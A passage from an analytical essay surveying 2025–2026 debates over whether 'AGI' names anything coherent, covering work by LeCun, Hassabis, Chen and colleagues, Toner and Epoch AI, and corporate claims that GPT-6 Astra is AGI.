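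*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) concludes that applying the human theory to these models is a category error, but its evidence is poor. One of its two scoring methods required an exact match, so a model that answered "The capital of France is Paris" should have failed a question whose expected answer was "Paris". Yet this method gave every model 100% on knowledge, while the more lenient method gave them 25% to 62%. These scores look like the result of a marking error, and they are weak evidence about the theory.

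Haznitrama and colleagues found better evidence of a mismatch. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models and gave versions to small groups of people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. People did worse when they had to remember their earlier moves, and made almost no mistakes when they could see them. The models could always see their earlier moves, but several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the versions of the tests that were harder for people.

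Krakauer's results also suggest that machines' abilities may divide up differently. After he removed the first component, school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53) and competition mathematics with science (0.59). Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability. With 19 models this is only a hint, but it is a reason to derive the structure of machine abilities from machines' own scores.

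Anyone who defines AGI by human breadth needs a list of what people can do, so it is reasonable to use the human theory as a checklist. It isn't yet justified to use it as a theory of how machines work, or of what one score implies about another. Among people, Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, are so closely tied to g that a high score is a fair sign of doing well on other mental tests. Among Haznitrama and colleagues' ten models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results don't support inferring that a model that does well on Raven's matrices will do well at anything else.

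## 2025 and 2026: Whether AGI names anything, once companies say it is here

If one good score is such weak evidence of a model's other abilities, showing that AGI has arrived should take a lot of evidence. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said it had arrived, and neither proposed a test. By then researchers had been arguing for more than a year and a half about whether to give up the term.

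### A bad goal and a coherent product

In February 2025, sixteen researchers, including Eryk Salvaggio, asked their field to stop aiming for AGI. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), describes six "traps" that they think the goal makes worse.

One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they agree. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do. But according to press reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very good advertising program might meet the second definition without meeting the first.

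Another trap is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and how much its performance surprises people. They also object to definitions that claim to be neutral about values. They say intelligence is like health, because calling something intelligent involves judging which abilities are desirable.

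The comparison with health supports their advice better than it supports the view that AGI names nothing. Health is real, even though people disagree about what counts as good health and a hospital does better with a specific goal, such as fewer infections, than with "more health".

They admit that they can't rule out that better definitions would avoid the traps. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it promises to unite the field, whereas they want researchers to pursue many goals. They also think the word's associations with utopia and catastrophe would survive any careful definition. Both points are about what researchers should aim for, and AGI could still happen even if nobody should aim for it.

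Shannon Vallor made a stronger claim in October 2025, comparing general intelligence to phlogiston because scientists now divide intelligence into many capabilities that can occur in different combinations. The physics blog 4gravitons partly agreed, since computers can vary independently in memory, speed and how well they learn. It called general intelligence a mirage as a scientific goal, but defended AGI as a kind of product, like a word processor.

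In the 1960s, offices employed many people, mostly women, to produce documents. No scientist discovered a single ability called word processing, but people know what a word processor is. Word processors transformed offices without doing everything a secretary did. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that can do enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

This defence avoids the comparison with phlogiston because it doesn't suppose that a hidden power makes the machine work. But it assumes that intellectual tasks come in bundles that a machine can take over together. A machine that did 90% of every job might replace hardly anyone if the remaining 10% required a person to be there all day.

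### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. People think they are general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the argument that followed. The illusion he described is about breadth, not agency. He treats agency separately, and also said that a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

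His main example was chess. "We suck," he said, because we don't have enough memory to search through all the possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so a system with the same design could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and jumbo jets, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

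The distinction between general and universal is sound, but the argument about Turing machines applies to much more than people. A pattern in the Game of Life can also run any program, and so can a laptop with unlimited memory and time, including any program that learns. People differ from both in how much they can learn in a lifetime.

Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better because it is about what people have done. Our ancestors never needed to design an aeroplane, so our ability to design one is evidence that we can handle problems very different from the ones that shaped our brains. This is much closer to what most people mean by generality.

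### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out his side of the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't actually good at chess. A program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult to write, they reason, so he is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess.

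Carlsen's weakness against chess computers doesn't make him less general, because generality is about how many things he can do rather than how well he does one of them. The program that beats him can't do everyday tasks such as ordering lunch. The other example, echolocation, is more relevant because people can hardly do it at all. Even so, some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and engineers have built sonar.

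They reply to Hassabis that, with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true, but like the no free lunch theorem, it applies to every finite machine. If being general meant handling most possible problems, we couldn't use the word "general" to distinguish Carlsen from a chess program.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, so that someone could in theory build a system that meets it. It must be consistent, which they take to mean that any system that meets it really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find a fault in every definition they examine, including these four.

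| Definition | Fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in all computable environments | It is a scale, and a system can have a low score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because people are not general | Such a machine is possible whatever we call it |
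| Chollet: efficient learning over a range of tasks | Not consistent, because Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense | Generality can have degrees |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing | Testers can sample tasks, as pollsters sample voters |

The first two criteria together rule out almost every definition of AGI, but only if "general" means "everything". In that case, a definition that covers everything isn't feasible, and anything narrower is inconsistent. But "general" seldom means "everything". Doctors who don't perform heart surgery can still be called general practitioners without contradiction.

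Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be told that they are arguing about a word. They answer that the wrong idea of generality has led researchers to try to imitate people, which they consider far too limited a goal. They may be right, but like Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, they are objecting to the goal, which doesn't show that the concept of AGI contradicts itself.

Their argument about feasibility relies partly on the no free lunch theorem and partly on energy. They say that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This assumes that the system has to learn each task separately, but a child who learns to carry a digit can add infinitely many pairs of numbers.

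They propose to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. (Their summary mentions only "anything important that we can do".) They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

This brings generality back under another name. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the definitions they reject for being based on people. It also doesn't specify which tasks count. Suppose one system learns nine tasks in an hour each but needs 100 hours for a tenth, while another needs five hours for each of the ten. The averages are 10.9 hours and five hours, so the second system seems to learn faster. But if the tenth task doesn't count, the first system learns five times as fast.

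Somebody therefore has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't precisely defined utility, and call the choice of definition "largely orthogonal" to their arguments. But their measure can't rank these two systems without a definition, so SAI is underspecified in the same way as AGI.

They also argue that the same AI should not both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry, since a specialist would do better at either task. This may be good advice for engineers, but a system that could learn to specialize in either task would have a kind of generality, like a school-leaver who could train as a surgeon or a plumber.

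### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view in *Nature* the same month. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. They say we should judge machines the same way.

Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, lists three levels of evidence:

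- The first is basic literacy and an adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test.
- The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think that the leading language models had already reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. They also don't think it requires autonomy, which is why they could use the Oracle of Delphi as an example.

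Chen and colleagues disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues about learning. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to get there is just as good as one who took a year. That is true for a match tomorrow, but if both players had to learn an unfamiliar game by Friday, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. A machine could therefore already be an AGI by the standard in *Nature* and be far from one by Chollet's.

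Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a look-up table that stored a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. People used to answer that such a table would have to be bigger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is beside the point, because the example shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. He thinks language models show that a system can do this fairly well without being so big.

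The table's size matters more than Maudlin allows. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 300 letters and spaces, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Any real system that replies sensibly to a wide range of new messages must therefore work out its replies using something vastly smaller than a table. This doesn't show that it works them out as we do, which is what Maudlin means by intelligence. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not a guarantee of it, and a table that nobody could build does little to weaken that evidence. If AGI is only a level of performance, the table would qualify regardless of how it produced its replies.

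Kenny Easwaran thought the important step came earlier, when Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, although they call it "coherent and philosophically interesting". Setting it aside was odd, because two months before, LeCun had defended it in public and the head of Google DeepMind had answered him.

They lose little by setting it aside, though, because Chen also states the conclusion as a comparison: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". LeCun could accept that sentence without believing that anyone has general intelligence, but he would still have to be persuaded that the models' abilities are as broad as ours.

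Easwaran suspects that people who talk about general intelligence confuse human intelligence with Turing's idea of universal computation. A universal machine can do whatever any other computing machine does, but usually much more slowly. If acting intelligently includes acting quickly enough, a universal machine may be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates. This also weakens Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines.

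Easwaran thinks humans are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators. But the abilities of corporations, Wikipedia and some neural networks may be too different from ours for either side to count as more general. If so, a language model can be more general than Deep Blue even though there is no answer to whether it is as general as a person.

A reply on a philosophy blog, *Turing cycles*, reached a similar conclusion. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", which machines have in one sense but not in another. It also objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence and robots from films. A reader who accepts their modest claim could therefore end up believing a much bigger one.

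### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, also doubt that machines and people belong on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are countless ways to list and weight those goals and environments, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the usual picture of narrow AI at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

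They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, a change to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood the image.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that these programs respond consistently to image features that people can't see. They add that optical illusions fool people, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. In their view, a bizarre failure on one task does not by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence, and success on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has broad abilities.

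The rule is fair, but someone could abuse it by dismissing every failure as a harmless blind spot. How much a failure matters depends on how many other tasks it affects. Optical illusions rarely stop anyone from doing a job, whereas a machine that forgot every correction overnight would be bad at most jobs.

The lack of a single scale also doesn't rule out a threshold. To get a driving licence, a person needs good enough eyesight, control of the car and knowledge of the road signs, and nobody has to weigh these against each other. We could define AGI by a list of minimum standards too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that any list is arbitrary and favours what humans happen to be good at, but someone who wants to know whether a machine can do human work has a good reason to favour those things.

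They also predict that as long as machines work differently from us, they will probably remain worse than us at some things, however good they become at others. On a strict definition, then, AGI might not arrive until long after machines have overtaken us at most intellectual work, if it arrives at all.

### Clear from a distance

Many people who use the term AGI accept that it is vague but defend it as a useful approximation. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared it to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away and becomes vague on arrival. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether the journey will end in San Francisco or San Jose, because nearly all of the roughly 2,900-mile route is the same. By Oakland, the driver needs to know which city to head for.

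Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was a helpful word for the general direction when it came into use in the early 2000s, because every AI system was then far outside the cloud. Today's best systems are inside it, satisfying some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so the word makes different listeners think of different things. Toner would have dropped it in 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT was obviously general in some sense and obviously below human level in most ways.

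She explains that the vagueness used to seem harmless because AI that improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, would have met all the definitions at about the same time. AI has instead improved unevenly, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

This limits any defence of AGI as an approximation. Like Dennett's real patterns, an approximation is worth having while its errors are tolerable, and which errors are tolerable depends on its purpose. Treating the Earth as flat is accurate enough for gardening but not for running an airline. Saying "AGI is a long way off" was useful in 2005, but in 2026 a listener learns very little from "AGI is two years away" unless the speaker defines the term.

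Toner suggests naming particular milestones instead. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious. These could arrive in any order, and some might never arrive. She would keep "superintelligence" for now because it is still far away. One reader replied that misleading definitions of the word were already appearing.

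Toner's argument is about communication and doesn't imply that there are no facts about AGI. Apart from borderline cases, a machine either meets a particular definition or doesn't. The term could become useful again if a machine met every serious definition, because people could then call it an AGI without first agreeing on a definition.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next model would "cross most people's AGI threshold".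 Toner would expect roughly this kind of answer from someone passing through the cloud.

Reporters also asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his reply that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

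Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre, who had called its location "the birthplace of AGI". On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot (2026).

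Huang's financial motive is a reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't make his claim false, any more than an unreliable feeling about chatbots would. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

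Forrester accuses Marcus in turn of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. If they are, a machine could fail most of the ten and still be as broadly capable as an ordinary adult. Marcus was right that Huang's claim couldn't be checked as it stood, but anyone who denies that AGI has arrived also needs to say what would count as AGI.

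AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The evidence was mixed:

- On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.
- For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, the evidence came from earlier GPT models.
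- The list also includes tests of physical ability, such as Steve Wozniak's challenge to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no language model could do without a robot.

AGI Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and asked what exactly we are testing. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. A correct solution would be at the superhuman level that Chen and colleagues described, but it would be another model's discovery, so it can't support the claim that Astra is an AGI. The claim is easier to defend if "AGI" can mean everything a company's systems can do between them, but it then describes something more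 like Drexler's collection of services than one machine.

### Advanced mathematics and ordinary work

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch also tested Astra on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65%.

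They give several reasons for the gap between benchmark results and performance at work. Benchmark designers often aim to show progress over earlier AI systems, not to compare AI with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks also required models to find the information they needed and use several tools, as Epoch's staff have to.

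Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for Epoch's employees on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

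A model could average 82% and never reach the standard. For example, if an editor publishes only reports that meet at least 19 of 20 requirements, a model whose reports always met 16 would score 80% and never have one published.

The results suggest that these models can't replace Epoch's staff. They are also some evidence that the models aren't AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, though one small research group is a poor sample of the economy. They are weaker evidence about whether the models are as broadly capable as a typical person, because most adults would also fail Epoch's standard, and hardly any could solve a single problem in FrontierMath's top level.

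Unlike Huang, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, had started by defining AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) took it to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that someone can do with a computer. He noted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He thought it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses were harder to describe because they no longer came from simple errors or invented facts.

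Epoch's results, published eight days later, fit that "almost" quite well. They also test whether the term is useful for prediction. Someone who heard in September that AGI had arrived, and took this to mean that a machine could do any expert's computer work, would have wrongly expected the models to meet Epoch's standard. But it would also have been wrong to think of Astra as a narrow mathematics program and expect it to fail almost completely at designing graphics and planning research, since it scored 65%.
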